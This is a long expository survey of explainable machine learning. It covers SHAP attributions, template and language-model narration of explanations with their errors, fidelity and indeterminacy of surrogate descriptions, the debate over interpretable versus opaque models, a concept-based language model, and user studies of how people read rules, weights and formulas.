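If the debts come first, revealing them adds 16 − 10 = 6 percentage points. If they come second, it adds 30 − 12 = 18. Their SHAP value is the average, 12 points. For short employment, the two changes are 2 and 14, so its SHAP value is 8. The total is 10 + 12 + 8 = 30, as it should be.

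A model's average risk is 10%, but it predicts 30% for a person with high debts and short employment. High debts alone add 6 points to the average, short employment alone adds 2, and the combination adds the other 12. SHAP splits those 12 points equally between the two features, so the SHAP value for debts is 12 points. "Your debts added 12 points to your risk" is a fair description of that value, but "With typical debts, your risk would be 18%" is wrong, because the model's average risk for short employment alone is 12%. A list of SHAP values doesn't show how much of each value comes from a combination.

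A scorecard adds the points for each feature separately, so revealing a feature always changes the total by the applicant's points for it minus the group's average, whatever else is known. The shortfalls in the scorecard table are therefore SHAP values with the sign reversed. φ₀ is 122 if the reference group is all applicants and 102 if it is those who just passed, and subtracting the total shortfall gives the applicant's score of 80 in both cases (122 − 42 and 102 − 22). An analyst who uses SHAP on an opaque model also has to choose a reference group, the same choice that changed both reasons in the lender's letter.

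The analyst also has to decide how the unrevealed features vary. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) distinguishes a version that ignores connections between features from one that preserves them. The scorecard calculation above uses the first version, which makes the program try impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The second version can give a feature credit for information it shares with others. Computing exact values is also difficult because 20 features form more than a million sets, but an algorithm for decision trees finds them quickly by using the structure of the trees.

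### Filling in a template

A program can turn SHAP values into sentences without a language model. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, describe a template that works as follows:

1. Calculate the SHAP values for one person.
2. Separate the features that raised the predicted outcome from those that lowered it.
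3. Describe each numerical feature as above or below average.
4. State the prediction, justify it with the features that raised it in order of importance, and add the others as a caveat.

The applicant might be told, "The model predicts that you will not repay because your debts are above average and your length of employment is below average, although you have more bank references than average." If the program works correctly, it puts every feature on the correct side of "although". But the sentence leaves out the size of each feature's effect, so a reader can't tell whether the first reason mattered slightly more than the second or ten times as much.

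Calling the applicant's debts "above average" can also mislead, because a reader will assume that lower debts would have reduced the risk. Rossberg and colleagues used a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can assign a high risk to values in the middle of a range and a low risk to values on either side. The sentence could therefore be true even if lower debts would not have reduced the risk.

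How well a template works also depends on whether readers understand the features it names. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan refused because of low income and a low value for "character". The applicant will understand the first reason but probably not the second. The team had people rate how well they understood each feature, then trained a model on five features that were both informative and easy to understand. A second model used the five most informative features regardless of the ratings.

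When people rated the resulting explanations one at a time, those with the easier features scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. When people compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the ones with the easier features more often than chance. Using the easier features reduced accuracy only slightly. Choosing understandable features before training therefore seems worthwhile, although the evidence for a benefit comes only from the direct comparison.

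### Letting a language model write the text

A language model can produce a more natural explanation and add background that the reader lacks. XAIstories (David Martens and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn SHAP values into a short narrative. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the XAIstories user studies found the narratives convincing and useful for communicating with laypeople. Explingo (Alexandra Zytek and colleagues, 2024) also uses a language model to grade the narratives.

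Dwiyanti and colleagues' ContextualSHAP is a software package that sends ChatGPT a table of SHAP values and an image of the usual SHAP chart to get a written explanation. The developer can add the purpose of the model, clearer feature names, and descriptions of what each number means, such as which sex is coded as 0 and which as 1. The developer also chooses the language and whether the text is for a general reader or an expert. With GPT-4o, an explanation took about 15 seconds and cost $0.017.

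They added this context because their first attempts, which gave ChatGPT only the SHAP output, often produced inaccurate or misleading summaries. ChatGPT sometimes confused the two numbers at the ends of the chart: f(x), the prediction for the person, and E[f(X)], the average prediction. In the loan example, this would mean telling someone with a 30% risk that it was 10%. The package now defines both symbols in every prompt and adds a reminder that a prediction is not a diagnosis.

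In a test on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, users found the texts easier to understand than charts alone, though Dwiyanti and colleagues call these findings preliminary. One text describes AST, the most influential test, as an enzyme in the liver and muscles and adds that high levels might indicate liver damage. This is useful medical background rather than a finding about the model, but a reader could easily mistake it for the reason the model relies on AST.

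### What raised the ratings

Lukassen and colleagues tested which choices improve such texts. Their models predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. They varied the forecasting model, the attribution method (SHAP, LIME or none), the language model that wrote the text, and the style of prompt. This produced 660 explanations of at most 200 words. Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to laypeople, relevance to experts, and helpfulness. The averages were:

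| What varied | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Language model | DeepSeek-R1 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29, Llama 3 8B 3.90 |
| Forecasting model | XGBoost 4.38, random forest 4.23, neural network 4.19 |
| Attributions | SHAP 4.28, LIME 4.28, none 4.24 |
| Prompt | from 4.44 (merging seven drafts) to 4.01 |

The choice of language model mattered most, accounting for half of the variation in relevance to experts. The attributions accounted for 2% and made no significant difference to the other three ratings. However, DeepSeek-R1 was one of the judges and may have rated text in its own style more highly. The three language models that wrote the explanations are also old by now, so their ranking matters less than the size of the gaps between them.

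Explanations of better forecasts received better ratings, but this may have little to do with the quality of the explanations. The prompts included each forecasting model's typical error, and the judges considered, among other things, whether a layperson could tell if the forecast deserved trust. Explanations of better forecasts could report smaller errors, which may have raised their ratings.

A plain instruction scored 4.35. Having the language model write seven drafts and merge them raised this by only 0.09 and used about seven times as much text. The averages don't establish Lukassen and colleagues' conclusion that asking the model to reason step by step makes explanations worse. They used the step-by-step prompts only with GPT-4o and Llama 3, because DeepSeek-R1 reasons step by step anyway. Those two models averaged about 4.10 over all prompts, which is lower than the 4.17 for the simpler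 of the two step-by-step prompts.

They also report what they call an interpretability paradox. SARIMAX, a classical statistical model whose coefficients experts can read, got the worst explanations. Without attributions, texts about it averaged 4.10, compared with 4.39 for XGBoost and about 4.17 for the other two models. SARIMAX forecast better than those two but accounted for less of the variation in electricity use than XGBoost. The prompts for SARIMAX contained a full table of coefficients and statistical tests, which is harder to put into plain language than a list of recent readings. These language models explained SARIMAX poorly to a lay audience, but a person who knows the method might do much better.

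Lukassen and colleagues prompted a language model to explain why a forecasting model had produced its forecast. For XGBoost, the random forest and the neural network, a language model without attributions was given the inputs and the output but not how the forecasting model had used the inputs, so any reason it gave was a guess. These texts still scored 4.49 for accuracy, compared with 4.53 with SHAP. The score was high partly because the judges were told to check only the information provided and not to penalise missing information. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The researchers did not test whether the texts help people make better decisions.

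### Errors that narration adds

A narrator can reverse a sign, for example by writing that high debts lowered the risk. It can also get a size wrong, as when ChatGPT confused the average with the prediction, or invent a cause. The accuracy rating combines these errors in one number, so it doesn't show how often each occurs. Llama 3 averaged 4.18 and GPT-4o averaged 4.73, which suggests that the weaker model made more mistakes.

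An example that Lukassen and colleagues print shows how a text can get the signs and sizes right and still go beyond the evidence. The forecast is 175.44 kWh and the baseline is 152.00. The prompt lists these SHAP values:

| Feature | SHAP value (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Use one week earlier | +12.34 |
| Use two weeks earlier | −5.21 |
| Use three weeks earlier | +3.45 |
| Week of the year | −8.12 |
| Public holidays | +2.89 |

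The generated text correctly reports that last week's use added about 12 kWh, the season subtracted about 8 and the holiday added about 3. It then suggests that autumn weather may reduce the need for heating or cooling, and that people spend more time at home on holidays. Both ideas are plausible, but the model had no data on the weather or on who was at home.

The text also calls last week's use the strongest factor. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline, which is 23.44 kWh here, but the five listed values total only 5.35 kWh. The four earlier weeks missing from the list would have to contribute the other 18.09 kWh, and one of them could have mattered more than last week.

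A program can catch many of these errors by comparing every stated direction and amount with the SHAP values and checking that the values add up to the prediction. Asking a language model to do the checking helped less. In one of Lukassen and colleagues' prompting methods, GPT-4o graded each draft against the attributions and the writer revised it, up to six times. This raised accuracy only from 4.70 to 4.74 and used more than four times as much text as the plain instruction.

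Both checks could miss the remark about autumn weather, because SHAP values don't measure why a feature matters. A lender can avoid the problem by having a program choose the reasons and instructing the language model only to word them, without adding causes. Someone still has to check that the language model followed this instruction, because Regulation B requires the stated reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored.

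## When precision and comprehensibility conflict

Suppose the analyst says that the message classifier marks a message when "the customer complains that money owed is late". Someone has to apply this description to each message to get a yes or no, and two competent readers may answer differently for some messages.

Reader A counts every message about a late payment, even a polite question about when a refund will arrive. Reader B counts only outright complaints. With invented figures for the same 1,000 messages, of which the classifier marks 200, their results are:

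| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the reader marks | 210 | 150 |
| Of these, the classifier also marks | 175 | 140 |
| Only the reader marks | 35 | 10 |
| Only the classifier marks | 25 | 60 |
| Fidelity | 94.0% | 93.0% |

Reader A marks 210 messages, including all 150 that reader B marks, so they disagree on 60. The classifier marks 35 of those 60, so A is right about 35 and B is right about the other 25, which is why their fidelity is nearly the same.

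An explanation therefore needs two measurements. Fidelity compares one reader's answers with the model's. Indeterminacy compares the readers with each other:

indeterminacy = share of inputs on which two competent readers give different answers

Here it is 6%. When the only answers are yes and no, two readers disagree exactly where one of them is right and the other wrong, so

indeterminacy = A's error rate + B's error rate − 2 × share of inputs on which both are wrong

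In the example, both readers are wrong about the same 35 messages, so they disagree on 6% + 7% − 2 × 3.5% = 6% of messages. Other readers with the same two fidelities could disagree on as few as 10 messages or as many as 130, depending on how many errors they share. Average fidelity alone therefore doesn't show whether an experiment's participants understood the explanation in the same way.

The three-word point score also has a fidelity of 93.0%, but its indeterminacy is zero once the features have been measured, provided everyone adds correctly. People may still measure the features differently. For example, two clerks counting words by hand may disagree about whether "refunded" counts as "refund", and two hospitals may use different cut-offs for high blood pressure.

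Even when features are measured, people can agree on every answer and still learn little. Everyone who applies AQ21's rule about Gene-1783 gets the same result, but most people learn nothing about tumours from it. A familiar label can also hide part of what a feature measures. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Readers can use the model's arithmetic to calculate correctly what happens when the feature changes, but they can't learn from the label that gender is involved.

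### The price of settling every case

The analyst could add "including polite questions about when the money will arrive". If that settles all 60 disputed messages in A's favour, the indeterminacy falls to zero and both readers reach 94.0%. But the sentence is now more than twice as long, and it is still wrong about 60 messages. Precision and comprehensibility conflict at this point, because each further exception would probably cover fewer messages while making the description longer and harder to understand.

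Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. They consider an explanation from which a program could calculate the AI system's output probabilities for any input, as precisely as desired. They call such an explanation completely faithful, although it has to match only the system's behaviour and not its inner workings. Leaving out small terms, their result is

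length of the explanation + expected log perplexity ≥ expected complexity of the correct output, given the input

Log perplexity is low when the system gives the correct outputs a high probability. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. Intuitively, the inequality holds because the explanation can serve as part of such a program. Given a good system's probabilities, a short code is enough to pick out the correct output. The explanation and the code together can't be shorter than the shortest program, so a good system in a complex environment needs a long explanation.

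Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations in most applications should give up complete faithfulness and cover only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application. They also want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

The theorem is less restrictive for small decisions, because an output's complexity is never much greater than its length. A yes-or-no answer is one bit long, and the answers to all 1,000 messages together are only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. The inequality therefore seriously limits explanations of systems that write long texts or generate images, but it doesn't rule out a short, exact explanation of the message classifier.

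### Do simple models predict less accurately?

Whether an explanation matches a model is separate from whether the model predicts well. If a readable model is as accurate as the opaque one, the company can use the readable model and doesn't need a surrogate.

Rudin and colleagues criticize most research on explanation for starting from an opaque model without checking whether a readable one would do as well. They argue that explaining the opaque model can make matters worse, because the explanation may be false and may lead people to trust the model more than they should. A surrogate with 93% fidelity disagrees with the model on 70 of the 1,000 messages, and the affected customers have no way of knowing.

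The main example is again COMPAS, the secret score for defendants. It may need more than 130 inputs, and a typing error in one of them can change the result. The short rule list from Broward County uses only age, sex and prior offences, which a defendant can check.

Rudin and colleagues find no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They do accept that accuracy almost always suffers when a model becomes very sparse, as with the seizure score 2HELPS2B, which predicted slightly less well than a regression on 26 features. The two claims are compatible because sparsity is only one part of what they mean by interpretability. They also consider the whole process of building a model, in which people who can read the model will notice faulty data, repair them and fit a better one. They don't require readable models for advertising or for tasks where a person can check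 the result, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan.

Rudin and colleagues base part of their case on Rashomon sets, which are groups of almost equally accurate models. They cite work by Semenova and others showing that a large set is more likely to contain a simple model. They think such sets may explain why most methods perform similarly on tables of meaningful features, where even logistic regression is often hard to beat.

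INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* summarises a study of nearly 100 benchmark datasets, in which the researchers could use a simple model without losing accuracy in almost 70% of cases. Accuracy suffered in the rest. Simple models did particularly well on noisy data, but the researchers expect opaque models to be better for images, audio and video. They advise companies to try a simple model first and keep it unless an opaque one is clearly better.

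The reply by Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also centres on images and text. For decades, researchers tried to recognise objects and process language using hand-designed features, with poor results. Neural networks that learned their own features did far better. Crook and colleagues infer that some domains contain patterns too complex for a simple model. For example, nobody has managed to define a dog in terms of pixels, although nearly everyone can recognise one.

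They also make three objections to the argument from Rashomon sets:

- Nobody has shown that these sets are large in every domain, or that a large set must contain a simple model.
- A decision tree is easy to explain only while it is small, and a difficult task may need a huge one.
- A simple, accurate model may exist and still take too long to find.

Programs that compute Rashomon sets of small decision trees, often within seconds, have since weakened the last objection for tabular data. The other two still apply to raw text and images. For example, a tree that tests for words and phrases did much worse on film-review sentences than a tree of language-model prompts.

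Crook and colleagues propose treating development time as a third quantity alongside accuracy and explainability. With more time, a team can often improve both. They point out that a fair comparison gives both teams the same amount of time. If one team spends a year designing readable features, the other should get a year to investigate its opaque network.

The film-review result also connects this dispute with the two readers. A tree of prompts may have few branches, but its features are indeterminate because the answers depend on who reads the prompts.

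### A language model built around named concepts

Recent work tests whether a language model can be readable by design. Madsen and colleagues, a team at Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They first had language models tag millions of documents, then grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, each with a name and a one-sentence description. In training, Steerling learned to predict which concepts a passage contains and to choose its words by a sum:

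score of a word = contributions of named concepts + contributions of unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns the unnamed concepts itself, and the remainder is what neither kind of concept captures. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each word. The sum is exact, as in a point score.

The team trained smaller models with and without this structure, over a thousandfold range of computing power, to measure how much it reduced performance. The loss was small and didn't grow with scale. The concept module's share of the parameters fell from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to about 4% in Steerling.

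The team could compare the full-size Steerling only with other groups' models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling averaged 51.6% over seven benchmarks, while six models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, it fell further behind, averaging 33.6% over six benchmarks against an average of 45.4% for five other models. The models also differed in their training data, so neither gap measures how much interpretability lowers performance. The paired small models are better evidence, and they support the claim that the loss is modest.

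The team's decision to keep the remainder does show a conflict. Without it, concepts would have accounted for the whole of every score, but in a smaller-scale trial, removing it reduced the model's abilities too much. Before instruction training, concepts, including unnamed ones, accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. A person who reads all the named concepts behind a word therefore sees only part of the calculation.

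The automatic names did fairly well with human judges. Nine people looked at lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without seeing the names. They recognised a concept in 55% of their responses and judged the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 of the concepts, the automatic names fitted the word lists at least about as well as names written by other participants.

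This shows that the names are reasonable summaries of the word lists. It doesn't measure how much two people who know a name would agree about which passages contain the concept. Labels for features in other networks have had low specificity, so a good name doesn't guarantee low indeterminacy.

### Longer rules can be more convincing

A short explanation isn't always easy to follow. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) illustrates this with a joke from Randall Munroe, in which short driving directions are almost impossible to follow because they tell you to take every left turn except onto prime-numbered highways and streets named after presidents.

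They also distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility. They judge comprehensibility by the mistakes people make when applying a model. A model that predicts warmer weather on odd-numbered days is comprehensible, but hardly anyone would accept it.

To test whether people find short rules more plausible, Fürnkranz and colleagues generated 158 pairs of rules, each matching a short rule with a long one that covered a similar number of cases. The rules concerned traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The researchers chose subjects that participants would understand but couldn't easily check, so people had to rely on common sense. Across this and four related experiments, 390 people gave nearly 3,000 judgements. They showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subjects they slightly preferred longer ones.

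Two rules that different learning methods produced from the mushroom data suggest why. The first classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, and it covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The second has five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring. It covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The first rule is much quicker to apply, but the second describes the mushroom more fully. Similarly, a trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but a description that mentions only the trunk leaves out most of what people know about elephants.

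The content of a rule can matter more than its length. In earlier work by Paulheim, people liked the rule that a city has a high quality of life if many events take place there. They gave a poor rating to a rule about having at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000, although it was longer and also predicted well.

A preference for longer rules can mislead people. Adding a condition can never make a rule apply to more cases, but people sometimes judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, and Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss it as a possible influence on their results. Siala and colleagues found redundant conditions in decision trees. Removing such conditions makes the rules quicker to apply, but some people may then find the rules less convincing. A company that chooses explanations by how readily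 customers accept them could therefore end up keeping the redundant conditions.

### Several explanations at once

If no short explanation is right everywhere, one could offer several. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, starts from a theorem about single explanations. If an explanation is systematically wrong in some region of the data, its performance falls when inputs from that region become more common, while a correct model's performance need not fall. Reader B is wrong about 70 of the 1,000 messages. If the mix changed to 70% messages drawn as before and 30% messages like those 70, B's fidelity would drop to 0.7 × 93% = 65.1%.

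Li's remedy is a set of explanations that are each close to the true relationship between the features and the outcome, and that each lead to nearly optimal predictions when included in a model's input. One language model writes explanations without seeing a random 20% of the features. A second uses these explanations to predict outcomes, and a third revises the instructions when the predictions are poor. The system repeats this process with differently worded prompts to get varied explanations, then merges the results into a final one.

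Li reports that this system predicted customer churn, patient survival and clicks on live-streamed video more accurately than the alternatives. On this view, accuracy and explanation conflict only because designers pursue them separately. A smaller experiment illustrates the idea with simulated credit scores that follow a known formula. GPT-4o's typical error was 5.97 points with no explanation, 3.36 with an explanation containing 10% noise, and 0.81 with the true explanation. An imperfect explanation therefore helped considerably, though GPT-4o still made some errors when applying the true one.

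The theory is less convincing than these results. The theorem about shifting data also applies to a merged explanation that is simpler than the truth, because that is still a single explanation. Li's proof that suitable sets exist also assumes that a badly wrong explanation can't predict well. But if "refund" and "money" always occur together, an explanation that credits the wrong word predicts as well as one that credits the right word. Li leaves open whether people find such explanations useful, and the method has so far handled only tabular data.

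Merging can also discard real differences. Li trained several kinds of model on the simulated credit scores and found that their SHAP values differed, sometimes enough to change the order of the features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates disagreement that comes from repeated runs of the same procedure, from different models, and from different explanation methods. Averaging makes sense for random variation between runs, but averaging over different models may give a description that fits none of them. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that when models reach similar predictions by different mechanisms, their explanations should show the difference.

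The example of the two readers shows what is lost by merging. Suppose the analyst writes down both readings of the sentence about late money, one that includes polite questions and one that doesn't. The two descriptions agree on 940 messages and match the classifier on 905 of them, or 96.3%, a higher rate than either achieves overall. The classifier marks 35 of the other 60 and leaves 25 unmarked, so neither description does much better than chance on those. A clerk who has both descriptions can identify the doubtful messages and run the classifier on them.

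## What human readers can do with each form

A clerk who receives the four-line rule list for urgent messages may like it and feel sure of understanding it, but still mark the wrong messages. Researchers measure liking and felt understanding with ratings. They measure tested understanding by having people use the explanation, often to predict a model's output, and counting the correct answers. Fürnkranz and colleagues found no general preference for short rules, but they asked people only how plausible the rules were. Other experiments have tested understanding, and several of those also collected ratings.

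### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the complexity of rule sets. They wrote the rules by hand, about the food preferences and medical treatments of aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants had three tasks:

- Choose a food or drug that fits the rules for a particular alien.
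- Check whether a given food or drug fits.
- Decide whether that answer would change if one fact about the alien changed.

The team recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, mostly because the rest had failed the practice questions. The table shows how much each change added to the time people needed for a correct answer:

| Change to the rule set | Food rules | Medical rules |
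|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's answer | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more use of the same condition | +0.9 seconds | +1.9 seconds |
| One more new concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −7.9 seconds | −13.0 seconds |

A concept here is a combination of conditions that several rules share. In the message rules, an analyst could define "late refund" as "contains 'refund' and 'week'" and then use the name in those rules. One new concept took readers as much extra time as five or six more lines. A penalty that counts only rules, like the λ in CORELS, would leave out most of that extra time. The effect of repeating a condition was too small to distinguish from chance.

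Naming the concepts made people slower, even though names make the rules shorter. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions made the text harder to scan. They also cite a 2016 study by Schmid and others in which logic programs were sometimes faster to apply when they included intermediate concepts that people recognised. Whether a name helps may therefore depend on whether readers already know the concept.

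None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. People were told to put accuracy before speed, so they probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. However, they were less accurate when judging the effect of a changed fact than when choosing a food or drug, and in the experiments on length they also took 14 to 21 seconds longer. A rejected loan applicant faces this harder task when working out what would have changed the decision.

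Participants also rated how hard each rule set was to use, and they mostly rated the ones that took longer as harder. Lage and colleagues note that this may be because online workers earn more per hour when tasks are quick, which has little to do with understanding.

In the team's pilot tests, rules seemed easier to follow as a list than as paragraphs. This observation was informal, but it compared the same content in both forms. The team also cites a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and others, in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from an unordered rule set than from an ordered list. That fits the extra work readers must do to follow each "else" in an ordered list.

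### Seeing the weights of a linear model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight, and they saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-feature version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

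In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each new apartment, those who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw the actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. Seeing the model's weights helped people guess its predictions when there were two weights, but people who saw eight guessed worse than those who saw none.

Seeing the model's two weights helped people simulate it but did not help them use it better. They followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model did, and both groups would have made smaller errors, on average, by copying the model. The two-weight group reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the team repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

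The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom. Anyone who reads the weights could in principle predict this error, and the researchers had used the weights to design the case. But in both experiments, participants who saw the weights corrected the price less than those who did not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give two possible reasons. The extra numbers may have distracted people from the odd apartment, and those who had worked out the model's high price may have stuck too closely to it. Two further experiments support this account:

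- In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they met the model. Those who later saw the weights then corrected the error about as well as the others.
- In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Among them, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Without the warning, it again made corrections worse.

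These experiments used a single model, and the participants were not property experts. Still, the results suggest that people may miss a model's mistakes even when they can read the model. A bank could ask its staff for their own judgement before showing them a short scorecard, and flag unusual applicants automatically.

### Weights and rules for an opaque model

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether short explanations help people predict the outputs of two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The explanations included LIME's weighted features, Anchors' single rules, and a combination of several methods.

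The 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the network's outputs before and after seeing explanations, so each person's first round served as a comparison. The network was wrong on half of the original inputs, so people could not succeed by simply giving the correct answer. In one version, people studied explained examples and then predicted outputs for new inputs. In the other, they saw the explanation of one input and predicted the output for an edited copy.

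Before the explanations, people predicted 63% of outputs correctly for film reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows the change afterwards, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights) | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors (rule) | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Combination | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Between LIME and Anchors, only LIME on incomes showed a clear gain. That result needs some caution, because Hase and Bansal report 20 such comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass the usual threshold by luck. Two passed, this one and a method that shows a similar known example, which helped people with edited inputs. The margins of error for LIME and Anchors overlap heavily, so the experiment does not show that weights are better than rules.

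One film-review sentence shows how both forms can fail. The network classified the sentence as positive, and the Anchors rule gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. An edited copy replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the network classified it as negative. The Anchors rule no longer applied, so it gave no help with the copy. LIME gave the changed words tiny weights, which wrongly suggested that the edits would make no difference. Readers predicted the new classification correctly in only 7 of 13 cases.

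Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the network gave its answer. On the income task, the combination scored 5.1, second to LIME's 5.4, although it had hardly improved participants' predictions. Hase and Bansal then checked whether participants predicted more accurately when they had rated an explanation highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. There may be a small link, but the ratings could not replace the prediction test.

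### The same rules as a formula, in English and as a tree

In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), people read the same temporal logic specification in three forms. Temporal logic is a notation for conditions such as "the robot reaches the flag within 20 steps and never touches an opponent". Engineers write such specifications for robots, and programs can also learn them from data.

The 62 participants each judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. The specifications appeared as formulas, as decision trees, or as English text with the symbols translated and each condition on its own line.

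On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, so they were mostly right about valid specifications and mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss. Neither the form nor the length of the specification made a significant difference.

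People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, though the correlation was weak (0.28). Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The difference in confidence was statistically detectable, but Siu and colleagues call it negligible in practice.

The English version only replaced symbols with words, so a person judging a specification still had to imagine all the plans it permitted and look for one that lost. A sentence such as "this lets the robot stay at the flag and never come home" would probably have helped far more, but someone would have had to do that reasoning correctly to write it. The result is evidence against literal translation into English, but it does not show whether a good summary would help.

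Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed such specifications were interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone besides its authors.

### When an explanation does harm

An explanation can make people perform worse than they would without one. Researchers can check for this with Muggleton and colleagues' 2018 measure, which tests people after they have studied a learned logic program. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) compares people who have seen the program with people who work from examples alone, and calls the program beneficial if it improves performance and harmful if it lowers it.

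*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) sets out a conjecture called the cognitive window. Under this conjecture, a learned program does harm if people have to search through more possibilities than their working memory can handle. It brings no benefit if applying it takes as much mental effort as a solution that needs less background knowledge.

The conjecture concerns logic programs, but the apartment experiments fit it fairly well. Showing people eight weights made them worse at predicting the model, as one would expect if the calculation overloaded them. If the conjecture also applies to the message rules, a clerk who can already tell at a glance which messages the classifier marks would gain nothing from the rules, because they take longer to apply.

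### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Most tests cover only what the explanation states. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues added questions that could not be answered from the explanation, for which the correct response was "cannot infer". Their 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw explanations of a model that predicts disease risk. For about half of them, the model was a logistic regression with seven features, and for the rest it was a decision tree with three.

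Each person saw four explanations:

- the model itself, printed as a formula with its weights or as a tree
- a bar chart of how important each feature is overall
- a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary
- a sentence naming changes that would have given the person a low-risk result, such as a glucose level of 150 together with a body mass index of 30

On the answerable questions, people were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the sentence and 50% with the printed model. The answer was always "true" or "false", so guessing between the two would also have scored 50%. The result for the printed model is poor, given that experts consider such models transparent. People might have done better with whole-number points like those in the apnea score, since the regression formula included an exponential function.

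People did worse on the unanswerable questions with every form. They did best with the sentence, but even then only 39% recognised that they could not tell. Many took the two features it mentions to be the most important, which the sentence does not support because it describes only one set of changes that would be enough.

Participants rated the charts as easier to understand than the sentence or the printed model, and they did understand their content better. But the ratings did not indicate misreading. People who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

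These scores do not show whether a formula is better than a sentence, because readers answered different questions about each. The question about the printed model required a calculation, while the question about the sentence concerned a single change.

### Text added to numbers

ContextualSHAP, the package that has ChatGPT explain SHAP charts, grew out of an earlier survey by the same researchers. In that survey, people strongly preferred a chart with a ChatGPT summary to a chart alone. For the package itself, Dwiyanti and colleagues asked five laypeople and two doctors to rate their understanding from 1 to 5:

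| | Chart only | Chart and simple text | Chart and text with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The laypeople's rating of their confidence that they understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 to 3.8, but nobody tested their understanding. The doctors saw little difference between the two kinds of text and wanted the text to be shorter.

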